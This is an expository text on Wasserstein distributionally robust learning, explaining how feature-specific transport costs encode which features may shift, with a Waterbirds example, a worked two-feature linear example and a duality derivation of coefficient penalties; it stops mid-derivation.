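# Wasserstein transport costs that encode which features are allowed to shift

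## Prediction when some features may shift, and the Wasserstein ball

Wasserstein distributionally robust learning trains a predictive model for data that may differ from the training data. It fits the model to the worst case among all probability distributions within a set distance of the training data, where the distance is the minimum cost of moving probability from one distribution to another. The costs assigned to different moves determine which changes the model must withstand. For example, a practitioner may suspect that the background of a photograph predicts its label only because of how the data were collected. They can then assign a low cost to changing the background and a high cost to changing the object in the foreground. The worst case then consists mostly of altered backgrounds, so a model that relies on backgrounds does badly during training instead of after deployment.

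### Empirical risk minimisation and distribution shift

A training set holds N examples zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ), each with some features x and a target y, which in classification is the label. A loss ℓ(θ; z) scores how badly the model with parameters θ predicts example z. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard procedure, picks the θ with the lowest average loss on the training set:

min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

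This average is the expected loss under the empirical distribution P̂, which puts weight 1/N on each training example. Minimising it makes sense if future examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. If they come from a different one, which is called a distribution shift, a low training loss is weak evidence of a low loss on future examples.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset, Waterbirds, that illustrates the problem. They pasted birds from one photograph collection onto backgrounds from another, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images 95% of each kind of bird appear on their usual background, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021), while in the test images each kind appears equally often on land and on water. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) lists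 the training counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that classified each image by its background alone would therefore get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right (95%), but exactly half of the test images.

A neural network does better than that rule but shares some of its weakness. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier. Its average test accuracy was 97.3% when the four combinations of bird and background came in their training proportions, but its accuracy on the worst of the four was 60.0%. It classified every training image correctly, so the training error did not reveal the weakness. The pattern persists in more recent work. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), training on a random subset of Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, and a random subset with a larger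 share of unusual pairings gave 63.7%. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about much larger models, which may answer from the background even when the object is absent.

The background in these pictures is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the target in training but its relation to the target can change. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. The paper uses the example of cows, which mostly stand in green pastures, and camels, which mostly stand in deserts. If cows appear on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference is a clue that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow. Datasets like these two, each with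 its own joint distribution of features and target, are called environments.

The shape of the bird, by contrast, is a stable feature, one whose relation to the target stays the same across the distributions under consideration. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts*, write the features as X = {S, V}, with S stable and V not, and assume that in every environment

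E[Y | S, V] = E[Y | S],

with the right-hand side the same function of S throughout. This makes two demands. The relation between S and the target must not change, and V must add nothing to the prediction once S is known. Waterbirds comes close to meeting both, since the species settles the label whatever lies behind the bird. A network that still uses the background presumably does so because it reads the bird imperfectly from a few thousand pictures.

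Stability is a weaker notion than causation. Causal features are direct causes of the target, and it is commonly argued that they should also be stable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) states this as the assumption that the distribution of the target, given the causally relevant inputs, is the same in every environment. But a stable feature need not be causal. For example, a symptom is an effect of a disease, not a cause, yet it is a stable feature across hospitals where the disease is equally common and produces the symptom equally often.

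Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) handles distribution shift by choosing a family of distributions that might occur and training for the worst of them. Sagawa and colleagues used the family of all mixtures of the four bird-and-background groups. With early stopping, this group DRO reached a worst-group test accuracy of 86.0%. However, it requires a group label on every training image, and its family covers only changes in the proportions of the four groups. The Wasserstein ball is a different kind of family, defined using a transport cost on feature changes instead of group labels.

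### Transport plans and the Wasserstein distance

A transport cost c(z, z') is the price of moving one unit of probability from data point z to data point z'. It is never negative, and staying put costs nothing. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, also allow it to be infinite, which simply forbids the move. They picture two distributions P and Q as two piles of sand. A transport plan is an instruction for turning the first pile into the second, and it fixes how much sand goes from each origin to each destination. In formal terms it is a joint distribution γ of pairs (z, z') in which z alone has distribution P and z' alone has distribution Q. The Wasserstein distance is the average cost under the cheapest plan:

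W_c(P, Q) = inf_γ E_γ[c(z, z')]

Papers define "Wasserstein distance" differently. Kuhn and colleagues reserve the name for costs that are a power p of a metric, and take the p-th root at the end. Liu and colleagues use the name for other costs as well and take no root. The formulas below follow the second convention, as does most work on feature-dependent costs. With a squared cost, a distance of 4 here is a distance of 2 under the first convention.

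A small case shows the definition at work. Let x be a score for how much water the background of a picture shows. Distribution P puts probability ½ at x = 0 and ½ at x = 1, distribution Q puts ½ at x = 1 and ½ at x = 3, and the cost is the squared distance (x − x')². Call t the amount of probability that travels from 0 to 1. The other ½ − t at 0 must then go to 3. Since Q needs ½ at 1 in total, ½ − t of what was already there stays, and the remaining t moves on from 1 to 3. The bill is

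1·t + 9·(½ − t) + 0·(½ − t) + 4·t = 4.5 − 4t.

The largest possible t is ½, so the distance is 2.5, and the optimal plan moves the point at 0 to 1 and the point at 1 to 3. Leaving the point at 1 in place and moving the other from 0 to 3 would cost 4.5, because squaring makes one long move cost more than two short ones. Under the plain distance |x − x'|, every value of t gives a cost of 1.5, so all the plans tie. The choice of cost therefore matters even with two points and a single feature.

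### The ball, the radius and the minimax problem

The Wasserstein ball of radius δ around the training data contains every distribution that some plan can reach from P̂ at an average cost of at most δ:

B_δ(P̂) = {Q : W_c(P̂, Q) ≤ δ}

Robust learning then solves a minimax problem,

min_θ sup_{Q ∈ B_δ(P̂)} E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)].

This problem is often described as a game in which the learner chooses θ and an adversary then chooses the distribution in the ball that gives θ the highest expected loss. The radius δ limits the average transport cost, not the cost of any single move. With 100 training points, a squared cost and δ = 1, the adversary can move every point a distance of 1, or move one point a distance of 10 and leave the rest in place. If δ = 0 and every move has a positive cost, the adversary cannot move any points and the problem reduces to ERM.

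This construction was used against overfitting before it was used to protect against shift. In *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019) wanted a ball large enough to contain the distribution that generated the training sample, so that the worst-case loss would be an upper bound on the loss on new data from that distribution. For this purpose, the radius can shrink as the sample grows, but it can't when there is a real shift, because more photographs of waterbirds over water don't bring the training distribution any closer to one in which the birds sit on land.

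A Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared ball around a finite dataset contains only distributions that reweight the training points, as the definitions in Kuhn and colleagues imply. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions with examples that are not in the training set. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) describe this as robustness, in a sense, to unseen data.

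The adversary could also do damage by changing labels, and most of the methods that follow forbid this. Sinha and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, use a cost with two parts,

c((x, y), (x', y')) = c_x(x, x') + ∞ · 1{y ≠ y'},

where the indicator 1{y ≠ y'} is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree, and ∞ · 0 counts as 0. Changes in the features have a price c_x, and changes in the label have an infinite one. The effect is visible in the two-point case above. Suppose that in P the point at 0 is a waterbird and the point at 1 a landbird, and that in Q the landbird is at 1 and the waterbird at 3. The plan that cost 2.5 would turn a waterbird into a landbird and back again, so it is no longer available. The waterbird has to make the whole journey from 0 to 3, and the distance rises to 4.5.

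An infinite transport cost for changing labels is a strong assumption. Every distribution in the resulting ball has the same labels as the training set, in the same proportions, which Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call counterintuitive. The ball therefore excludes label noise and changes in how common waterbirds are. The assumption is reasonable enough for shifts in background, since a new background does not change the species. It is much less reasonable for changes to the bird itself, because an adversary who can redraw a gull as a sparrow and keep the label "waterbird" is training the model on mislabeled images. Liu and colleagues use this argument to justify a higher transport cost for changing stable features than for changing unstable ones.

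That leaves c_x. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) speaks of a transport cost that the decision-maker defines, and nothing in the mathematics of the ball settles the choice. With one stable feature s and one suspect feature v, a simple version is

c_x = λ_S (s − s')² + λ_V (v − v')²,

where λ_S and λ_V are the prices per squared unit. Equal prices give an isotropic cost and unequal ones an anisotropic cost.

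### A running example with two features

The following example is this text's own calculation, and later sections return to it. Let S, ε and η be independent standard normal variables, and let

Y = S + ε,  V = αY + η.

S is a cause of the target Y, and V is an effect of Y. α measures how strongly, and in which direction, V responds to Y, and it equals 1 in training. Arjovsky and colleagues use an example with the same structure, in which the noise in S and Y varies across environments while the link from Y to V stays at 1 in training.

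Take a linear predictor aS + bV with squared error, and enough data for sampling noise to be negligible. In training S has variance 1, V has variance 3, and their covariance is 1. The covariances with Y are 1 for S and 2 for V. ERM therefore solves a + b = 1 and a + 3b = 2, which gives a = b = 0.5. (The general formula of Arjovsky and colleagues gives the same coefficients when their noise variance is 1.) The prediction error is

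Y − 0.5S − 0.5V = 0.5ε − 0.5η,

with mean square 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The best predictor that uses S alone is S itself. It leaves the error ε, with mean square 1, so in training the use of V halves the error.

Now let α change to −1, so that V falls when Y rises, and keep the coefficients from training. The error becomes

Y − 0.5S − 0.5(−Y + η) = 1.5Y − 0.5S − 0.5η = S + 1.5ε − 0.5η,

with mean square 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. That is seven times the training error. It is also worse than predicting 0 for every example, which gives 2, the variance of Y. The predictor S still has error 1, as V plays no part in it.

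For a general α, the ERM predictor has error 1.5 − 1.5α + 0.5α². This is below 1 when α is between about 0.38 and 2.62, so V is still worth using if its link to Y weakens moderately. If the link might vanish (α = 0, error 1.5) or reverse, S alone is the better choice. The right weight on V therefore depends on how far α can plausibly move, which cannot be learned from the training data because all of it comes from α = 1.

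In one respect the example is harder than the setting of Liu and colleagues, because V adds information about Y even when S is known. The expectation of Y given S is S for every α, so S is stable. But in training the expectation of Y given both features is (S + V)/2, so ERM would not drop V however much training data it had. Whether V is spurious also depends on the range of shifts. If α were 1 in every distribution under consideration, V would be stable even though it is an effect of Y.

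The shift from α = 1 to α = −1 changes only V and leaves S and Y unchanged, so a Wasserstein ball can contain it even when label changes have infinite weight. With labels fixed, any transport plan must move the mean of V from Y to −Y within each value of Y. The average squared move is at least the square of the average move, which is 4Y², and subtracting 2Y from V attains this bound. Since Y² averages 2, the transport distance is 8λ_V, regardless of the weight on S. To contain the shift, the ball around the training distribution needs a radius of at least 8 when λ_V = 1 and 0.8 when λ_V = 0.1.

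## Which distribution shifts a transport cost allows

A practitioner's choice of transport cost and radius determines which shifts are allowed. In the running example, the reversal of α from 1 to −1 enters the ball at a radius of 8λ_V. Other shifts enter at smaller or larger radii, depending on the transport cost. In what follows, changing a label always has infinite transport cost.

### Equal, unequal, infinite and zero prices

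The simplest shift moves every example by the same amount, Δs in the stable feature S and Δv in the suspect feature V. Its transport cost is λ_S Δs² + λ_V Δv². With both weights, λ_S and λ_V, set to 1 and a radius of 1, the allowed shifts of this kind fill a circle. The adversary can raise V by 1 everywhere, S by 1, or both by about 0.71.

The effect of equal weights in the transport cost depends on the features' units. If a laboratory starts to record V in units a tenth as large, its values become ten times larger, and the transport cost of the same physical change becomes a hundred times larger. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, avoid this by measuring a shift relative to the variability in the training data. Their weight matrix is the inverse covariance of the changeable features among examples with the same label and the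 same underlying object, such as photographs of one person. If we group by the label alone in the running example, V has variance 1 within each group, so the rule gives λ_V = 1.

If λ_S rises to 100 while λ_V and the radius stay at 1, the circle becomes a narrow ellipse. A shift applied to every example can still move V by up to 1, but S by only 0.1. S can change a lot for a few examples, but the share whose S moves by d or more is at most δ/(λ_S d²), or 1% for d = 1. Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Uncertainty Propagation via Optimal Transport*, describe this as a strength of transport balls, which allow extreme values but limit how often they occur.

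An infinite price rules out even the rare large move. Sinha and colleagues suggest it for images in which an attacker can alter only a small region: every pixel outside the region gets an infinite price. Suppose that S has an infinite price, as the label already does. Any plan that moves some probability to a different value of S or Y then has infinite cost, so every distribution in the ball has exactly the joint law of (S, Y) found in training. The law of V given (S, Y) can still change in any way the budget permits. The transport distance reduces to

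W_c(P, Q) = E_{(S,Y)}[ W_V( P(V | S, Y), Q(V | S, Y) ) ],

where W_V is the transport distance for V alone, with cost λ_V(v − v')². One compares the two laws of V separately for each pair (s, y) and averages the results. *Information Constrained Optimal Transport* (2020) defines a conditional Wasserstein distance of this type, and Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen build theirs the same way, with the label and the identity of the object held fixed.

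If the transport cost on V is zero instead, changes in V don't count toward the radius, so even a ball of radius 0 contains every distribution obtained by changing V alone. If the cost on V is zero and the costs on S and Y are infinite, then at every radius the ball is the full set of distributions with the training law of (S, Y).

Kuhn and colleagues discuss a transport cost that is 0 for any move up to a distance r and 1 for any longer move. Under this cost, a ball of radius 0 is the ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius r, in which the adversary can move every example by at most r. This suits a practitioner who knows how far a feature can change but not how often it will.

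### Nested balls, and what equal radius hides

Raising the transport cost can shrink the ball of distributions within δ of P, but never enlarge it. If a cost c' is at least as large as c for every move, then the optimal plan under c' has an equal or lower total cost under c. So W_c(P, Q) ≤ W_c'(P, Q), and any Q within δ of P under c' is also within δ under c. Aolaritei and colleagues state this for transport costs in general, and also that a larger radius enlarges the ball.

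Liu and colleagues prove a sharper version for feature weights. They give each feature a weight of at least 1, with the smallest exactly 1, and use the squared weights as transport costs. The weighted ball is then strictly smaller than the isotropic ball of the same radius δ, provided that some distribution on the edge of the isotropic ball changes the law of the more heavily weighted features. The weighted ball still contains a distribution that lies a full δ away in the features with weight 1, so the adversary can shift those features as far as before.

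Liu and colleagues present the smaller ball as an advantage, since a learner that guards against implausible distributions loses accuracy without any benefit. But the smaller size also makes the method harder to test. If a weighted cost beats an isotropic one at the same radius, the weights may have been well chosen, or the isotropic ball may have been too big, in which case shrinking its radius would have helped as much.

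Whether a ball is smaller than the isotropic one also depends on how the transport cost's weights are scaled. Weights of 10 on S and 1 on V give a ball inside the isotropic one, while weights of 1 on S and 0.1 on V give a ball that contains it, although the ratio is the same. Multiplying all weights and the radius by the same number leaves the ball unchanged, so the second ball at radius 1 is the first at radius 10. With weights of 2 on S and 0.5 on V, neither the weighted ball nor the isotropic one contains the other.

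*Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) adjusts the radius of the Wasserstein ball to the matrix Λ in the transport cost, so that the ball keeps its statistical guarantee when Λ changes. To compare two costs for robustness to a known kind of shift, one can instead give each cost's ball the smallest radius that contains that shift. One can also try many radii for each cost and compare the best results.

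### The limit of an unlimited radius

Suppose the transport cost is infinite for changes in S or Y and finite for changes in V, and the radius grows without limit. For squared loss, the predictor with the smallest worst-case error is then E[Y | S], the best predictor that ignores V.

The proof is short. Write m(s) = E[Y | S = s], and let f(s, v) be any predictor. Choose a constant v₀ and let Q₀ be the distribution that results from setting V to v₀ in every example. This leaves S and Y alone and costs λ_V E[(V − v₀)²], so Q₀ is in the ball once the radius reaches that amount. Under Q₀ the prediction f(S, v₀) depends on S alone, and

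E_{Q₀}[(Y − f(S, V))²] = E[(Y − m(S))²] + E[(m(S) − f(S, v₀))²].

The cross term is zero because Y − m(S) has mean zero at each value of S. The worst-case error of f is therefore at least E[(Y − m(S))²]. The predictor m attains this bound because it does not use V, and every distribution in the ball has the same joint law of (S, Y) as the training distribution.

The argument also works with a finite radius. Moving V to a constant has the lowest transport cost when that constant is the mean of V, so a radius of λ_V Var(V) is enough. The same reasoning applies to losses other than squared loss, and leads to whichever function of S is best under the loss used.

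Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a related theorem without a transport cost. Their adversary can choose any distribution that keeps the law of Y given S from training, so it can also change how often each value of S occurs. In their proof, the adversary makes the remaining features independent of S and Y, which has the same effect as the constant. E[Y | S] is again minimax, even though the law of S can change.

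If a predictor uses V, unlimited shifts can make its loss arbitrarily large. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen study logistic regression on images whose changeable features enter linearly. Under their assumptions, the ordinary pooled estimator has infinite loss, with probability 1, once those features can shift arbitrarily far. In the running example, the ERM predictor's error also grows without limit as α moves away from 1.

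### How far α has to move

When λ_V = 1, moving α from 1 to α' has a transport cost of 2(α' − 1)², by the same calculation as for the reversal. ERM beats S alone when α' is between 0.38 and 2.62, and the transport costs of reaching these break-even points are 0.76 and 5.24, respectively.

The quadratic cost does not depend on the direction of a shift. The shifts to α' = 0 and α' = 2 both have a transport cost of 2, but ERM has an error of 1.5 after the shift to α' = 0 and only 0.5 after the shift to α' = 2. A practitioner who is sure that the link between Y and V can weaken but not strengthen cannot express this through λ_V.

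The ball also contains shifts that no change in α produces. For example, the adversary can subtract the noise ε = Y − S from V, which turns V into S + η. V then carries no information about Y beyond what S already gives, so no predictor can have an error below 1. The average squared move is the variance of ε, which is 1. With S at an infinite price, S alone is therefore already minimax at a radius of 1. (At smaller radii the robust predictor keeps some weight on V.)

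At that radius, α' can range only from 0.29 to 1.71. The predictor 0.7S + 0.3V has an error of at most 0.97 over this range, slightly less than the error of 1 from S alone. If only α could shift, the ball would be too conservative, because the learner must also guard against shifts that change V differently for every combination of S, Y and V.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues compare average performance across tasks in a Gaussian model with the same structure, where the coefficient linking Y to V varies at random between tasks. If the coefficient's mean is zero, the predictor based on S alone does at least as well on average as least squares on the pooled training data. If the mean is not zero, this holds only when the coefficient varies enough. In the running example, if future values of α average 1, their comparison favours S alone once the standard deviation of α exceeds 1.

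### When the limit is the causal predictor

E[Y | S] is the causal predictor if S consists of the direct causes of Y and no hidden variable influences both S and Y. The running example meets both conditions. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues show that causes are good candidates for S because the distribution of Y given its direct causes is the same in all environments if the environments differ through interventions on variables other than Y.

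But S can also include stable effects of Y. For example, if α were certain to remain 1, S would include V, and the minimax predictor would be the ERM predictor, (S + V)/2. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also look for the smallest set of features that is invariant and predicts best. Under standard assumptions about the causal graph, that set contains every direct cause of the target and may also contain direct effects.

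In image classification, the stable features may all be effects of the class. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen model the class as a cause of the image, because the object existed before the photograph. They note that the direction reverses if the target Y is the label a human annotator gave to an existing image, since the image then causes the label. The transport costs of changing each feature could be the same in both cases, because they depend on whether the feature's relation to Y will hold.

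Hidden confounding also makes the minimax and causal predictors differ. Let U, ν and ε be independent standard normal variables, with S = U + ν and Y = S + U + ε, where U is unobserved. Raising S by one unit raises Y by one unit, so the causal predictor is S. But S is also positively correlated with U, so E[Y | S] = 1.5S. If the transport cost of changing S or Y is infinite, the minimax predictor is 1.5S, which has an error of 1.5, while the causal predictor has an error of 2. If S were instead set independently of U, with the same variance, the error of 1.5S would rise to 2.5 and the causal predictor's would remain 2. The ball excludes that shift at any radius, because the shift changes the joint distribution of S and Y.

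Using infinite transport costs also assumes that changes in V do not affect the stable features. In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021), the changeable features may vary arbitrarily given their causes, while the mechanisms that produce the target and the stable features remain fixed. If a changeable feature causes a stable one, a change in the first would then change the second. In that setting, using all the stable features is minimax optimal under a condition on the causal graph, but in general a subset of them may do better.

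### Why causes get a high price although they change

Causal features shift in practice. Patients can be older in one hospital than in another, and houses can be larger in one district than in another. S still gets a high transport cost because the label stays fixed when the features move. A real change in a cause also changes Y, so moving S alone creates a false pair, like the sparrow labelled "waterbird". Liu and colleagues point out that nobody has observed the value of Y that would correct the pair.

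The gene experiments of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues illustrate the difference. In one example, the activities of genes A and B both correlate strongly with that of a target gene, but only A affects the target. When experimenters intervened on A, the target's activity changed too, and a linear model fitted to the other data predicted it well. When they intervened on B, the target's activity did not change, and the corresponding model failed. A transport move with a fixed label therefore accurately describes the intervention on B but not the one on A, where the label also changed.

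The same thing happens in the running example when S rises by 1 throughout a population. Y also rises by 1, so the predictor S keeps its error of 1. This distribution is outside the ball at every radius because its labels have changed. If the transport cost of shifting S is finite, the ball can contain the distribution in which S has risen by 1 and Y has not, where the predictor S has an error of 2. Training against this second distribution, which does not reflect how S behaves in the world, discourages the learner from using S.

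With equal weights on S and V, an isotropic ball large enough to contain the reversal of α makes both features useless. The adversary can make both features independent of Y by subtracting Y/2 from S and Y from V. This costs 0.5λ_S + 2λ_V, or 2.5 when both weights are 1. From that radius on, the minimax predictor is the constant 0, with an error of 2, and containing the reversal takes a radius of 8. Weighting S modestly more than V doesn't help, because for any λ_S up to 12λ_V, removing the information in both features costs no more than the reversal.

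Liu and colleagues found something similar in a simulation where Y = 5S + S² plus noise and V is again a noisy multiple of Y. They varied the radius from 0 to 20. As it grew, linear regression under an isotropic cost shrank its coefficients on both features, and its average error stayed well above ERM's. Under their weighted cost, the coefficient on V shrank while the coefficient on S changed little. Because they tested a range of radii, one badly chosen value is unlikely to explain the isotropic cost's poor average error.

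Another remedy is to redraw the label when the features change. *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* (Liang, 2022) analyses an adversary that moves the features, after which a new label is drawn from the true distribution of Y given X. The best predictor on the original distribution remains an equilibrium, so the learner gains nothing by dropping an informative feature. However, the approach assumes that the distribution of Y given all the features never changes, which is false for a spurious feature. Training on the moved examples would also require labels that nobody has observed. Costs derived from a causal model can let some effects change with their causes, but the model must be known.

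### What a high price on S gives up

A model that represents E[Y | S] correctly stays correct when the distribution of S changes but the distribution of Y given S does not. A misspecified model can become much less accurate. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, Y = 5S + S² + ε, with S and ε standard normal. The best linear predictor is 5S + 1, which has a mean squared error of 3. If the mean of S moves to 2, the error rises to 35. A model with a term for S² would have an error of 1 in both cases. If the transport cost of moving S is infinite, the Wasserstein ball contains no distribution in which S has shifted, so robust training cannot account for this shift at any radius.

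Lowering the transport cost on S would not help much here, because moving S with the labels fixed pushes the learner towards slopes below 5, while the best linear slope around S = 2 is 9. Liang's analysis points to a more basic problem. Covariate shift does harm when it moves the data in directions in which the training features never varied, because the model has no information about those directions. This calls for more varied data or a better model rather than a different transport cost.

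An infinite transport cost on S also removes protection against overfitting in a finite sample. If every training example has its own value of S, then E[Y | S] under the empirical distribution is a lookup table of the training labels. A sufficiently flexible model could reproduce this table and still be minimax, so some other form of regularisation has to prevent that.

Measurement error is a better argument for keeping the transport cost on S finite, because it changes the recorded value of S but leaves Y unchanged. Suppose a cheaper instrument adds independent noise of variance 1 to S. The predictor S then has an error of 2, and halving its coefficient reduces this to 1.5. The shift has a transport cost of at most λ_S, so a ball can contain it if λ_S is finite. The same holds for a slightly blurred photograph of a gull, which still shows a waterbird.

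## How duality turns the cost into a penalty on coefficients

For linear models, the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball has a closed form, so a computer can calculate it without searching the ball's infinitely many distributions one at a time. The closed form combines the ordinary training loss with a penalty on the model's coefficients, called the dual penalty. The transport cost determines how much each coefficient adds to this penalty.

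### Strong duality

Strong duality replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number γ:

sup_{Q ∈ B_δ(P̂)} E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] = min_{γ ≥ 0} { γδ + (1/N) Σᵢ sup_{z'} [ℓ(θ; z') − γ c(zᵢ, z')] }

On the right-hand side, a penalty of γ per unit of transport cost replaces the adversary's budget. For each training example separately, the adversary picks the destination z' that maximizes the loss minus this penalty.

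The easy half of the equation to prove is that the left-hand side can't exceed the right. Any Q in the ball can be reached by a plan with an average cost of at most δ. For every move from zᵢ to z' in that plan, the loss ℓ(θ; z') is at most γc(zᵢ, z') plus the supremum for example i. Averaging over the plan shows that the expected loss under Q is at most the expression in braces. This holds for every Q in the ball and every γ, so the inequality follows.

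It is harder to prove that the best γ closes the duality gap. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) proves this by constructing worst-case distributions. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) give a shorter proof in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Their proof covers any transport cost, any measurable loss and any starting distribution, subject to a measurability condition. This generality is useful here because some features may have an infinite transport cost and the running example starts from a whole population instead of a finite sample.

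### The worst case for a linear predictor

Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, apply duality to linear regression with the Mahalanobis cost

c((x, y), (x', y')) = (x − x')ᵀΛ(x − x') + ∞ · 1{y ≠ y'},

where Λ is a positive definite matrix. If Λ is diagonal, its entries are the prices λⱼ of the individual features. Let M be the mean squared training error of the predictor βᵀx, and let ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹} = √(βᵀΛ⁻¹β). Their result is

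sup_{Q ∈ B_δ(P̂)} E_Q[(Y − βᵀX)²] = (√M + √δ · ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹})².

The preprint's appendix has a minus sign where the dual should have a plus, and it omits the square on the residuals. Neither error affects the result, but they make the proof hard to follow, so here are the steps.

Write rᵢ = yᵢ − βᵀxᵢ for the residual of example i. If the adversary moves the features by Δ, the residual becomes rᵢ − βᵀΔ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

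|βᵀΔ| = |(Λ^{−1/2}β)ᵀ(Λ^{1/2}Δ)| ≤ ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹} · √(ΔᵀΛΔ),

with equality when Δ is parallel to Λ⁻¹β. Let B stand for ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹} and t for √(ΔᵀΛΔ), so that the move costs t². The adversary's problem for example i is then

sup_{t ≥ 0} (|rᵢ| + Bt)² − γt².

If γ is below B², this grows without limit as t increases. If γ is above B², the best choice is t = B|rᵢ|/(γ − B²), and the value is γrᵢ²/(γ − B²). Averaging over the examples and adding γδ gives

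γδ + γM/(γ − B²).

It remains to minimise this over γ. With u = γ − B², it equals

M + B²δ + uδ + B²M/u.

The sum of the last two terms is smallest at u = B√(M/δ), where it equals 2B√(Mδ). The total is therefore M + 2B√(Mδ) + B²δ, which is (√M + √δ · B)².

*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) obtains the same formula for any norm, with a radius that corresponds to √δ here. The penalty uses the dual of the norm in the transport cost. For example, if the cost is the square of the largest change in any single feature, the penalty is √δ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. The result is the square-root Lasso, a regression method that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016) had already established that case.

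### How the adversary moves the data

The optimal t and the direction Λ⁻¹β together give the worst-case move of each example:

Δᵢ = −rᵢ · √(δ/M) · Λ⁻¹β / ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹}

All the examples move along the same line, by distances proportional to their residuals. If the model predicts too low a value for an example, the adversary changes the features so that the prediction falls further. Moving example i costs δrᵢ²/M, which averages to δ over the examples, and multiplies its residual by 1 + B√(δ/M). The mean squared error after the moves therefore equals the worst case in the formula.

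With a diagonal Λ, feature j moves in proportion to βⱼ/λⱼ. The adversary changes a feature most when its cost weight λⱼ is small and its coefficient βⱼ is large in magnitude. The move also grows with the residual, so an outlier or a mislabelled example moves much further than one the model fits well. A few examples can use half of the transport budget if they account for half of the squared error.

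Stefansson and colleagues describe the worst case as adversarial training in which each example has its own perturbation budget. With the squared cost used here, the adversary divides the total budget in proportion to the squared residuals. Under an ∞-Wasserstein ball, every example has the same budget, as in the usual form of adversarial training.

### From prices to penalties

For a diagonal Λ, the learner minimises

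√M + √δ · √(Σⱼ βⱼ²/λⱼ).

A feature with a low weight in the transport cost therefore has a heavy penalty on its coefficient. If S has a weight of 100 and V a weight of 1, a coefficient on S adds as much to the penalty as a coefficient one tenth as large on V.

If the transport cost of moving S is infinite, its coefficient drops out of the penalty, leaving √δ · √(β_V²/λ_V). *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves this by forbidding movement in chosen directions, and uses the same construction to build penalties towards an earlier predictor. As the cost of moving V approaches zero, the penalty on any nonzero V coefficient grows without bound.

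A matrix with off-diagonal entries can price combinations of features. Suppose that brighter lighting raises two pixel values x₁ and x₂ by the same amount. The practitioner can give equal changes in both pixels a low price λ_low and opposite changes a high price λ_high, so that

βᵀΛ⁻¹β = (β₁ + β₂)²/(2λ_low) + (β₁ − β₂)²/(2λ_high).

The heavy penalty now applies to β₁ + β₂. A model that uses the difference x₁ − x₂ has β₁ + β₂ = 0, so it avoids this penalty. That makes sense because the lighting doesn't affect the difference. A diagonal matrix that gave both pixels a low transport cost would have penalised this model too.

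Blanchet and colleagues relate their formula to adaptive regularisation, in which statisticians give a larger penalty to features with little explanatory power. This rule would not protect against spurious features that explain the training labels well. The background in Waterbirds, for example, would get a small penalty. A method that learns Λ from data therefore needs some other source of information about which relations will hold after the shift.

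### When the coefficient on V reaches zero

If the transport cost gives S infinite weight, a large enough radius δ removes one or more suspect features V from the model entirely. Suppose each feature in V has weight 1, and let r be the residual of the best linear predictor that uses S alone. The learner minimises √M + √δ · ‖β_V‖. Both terms are convex, so it is enough to check whether a small step away from β_V = 0 reduces the sum.

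A step of length h in the direction of a unit vector e changes the mean squared error by −2h · eᵀE[rV], to first order. It therefore changes √M by −h · eᵀE[rV]/√E[r²]. Adjusting the coefficients on S at the same time makes no first-order difference, because r is already uncorrelated with S. The penalty rises by h√δ. The step that reduces the error most is along E[rV], and even this step does not pay if

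√δ ≥ ‖E[rV]‖ / √E[r²].

When V has price λ_V, the right-hand side is multiplied by √λ_V.

The δ at which the coefficient reaches zero is also the transport cost of subtracting r · E[rV]/E[r²] from V. This shift removes whatever V adds linearly to the prediction from S. The threshold does not depend on the units of Y, because rescaling Y multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number.

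In the running example at α = 1, the S-only residual is ε, and V = S + ε + η. Hence E[rV] = 1 and E[r²] = 1, and the threshold is δ = 1, which matches the earlier calculation that subtracted ε from V. For smaller radii the solution has a closed form. The prediction error is

Y − β_S S − β_V V = (1 − β_S − β_V)S + (1 − β_V)ε − β_V η.

With no penalty on β_S, the learner sets β_S = 1 − β_V and minimises

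√((1 − β_V)² + β_V²) + √δ · β_V.

Write w = 1 − 2β_V. The squared error is then (1 + w²)/2, and setting the derivative to zero gives w² = δ(1 + w²)/2. Therefore

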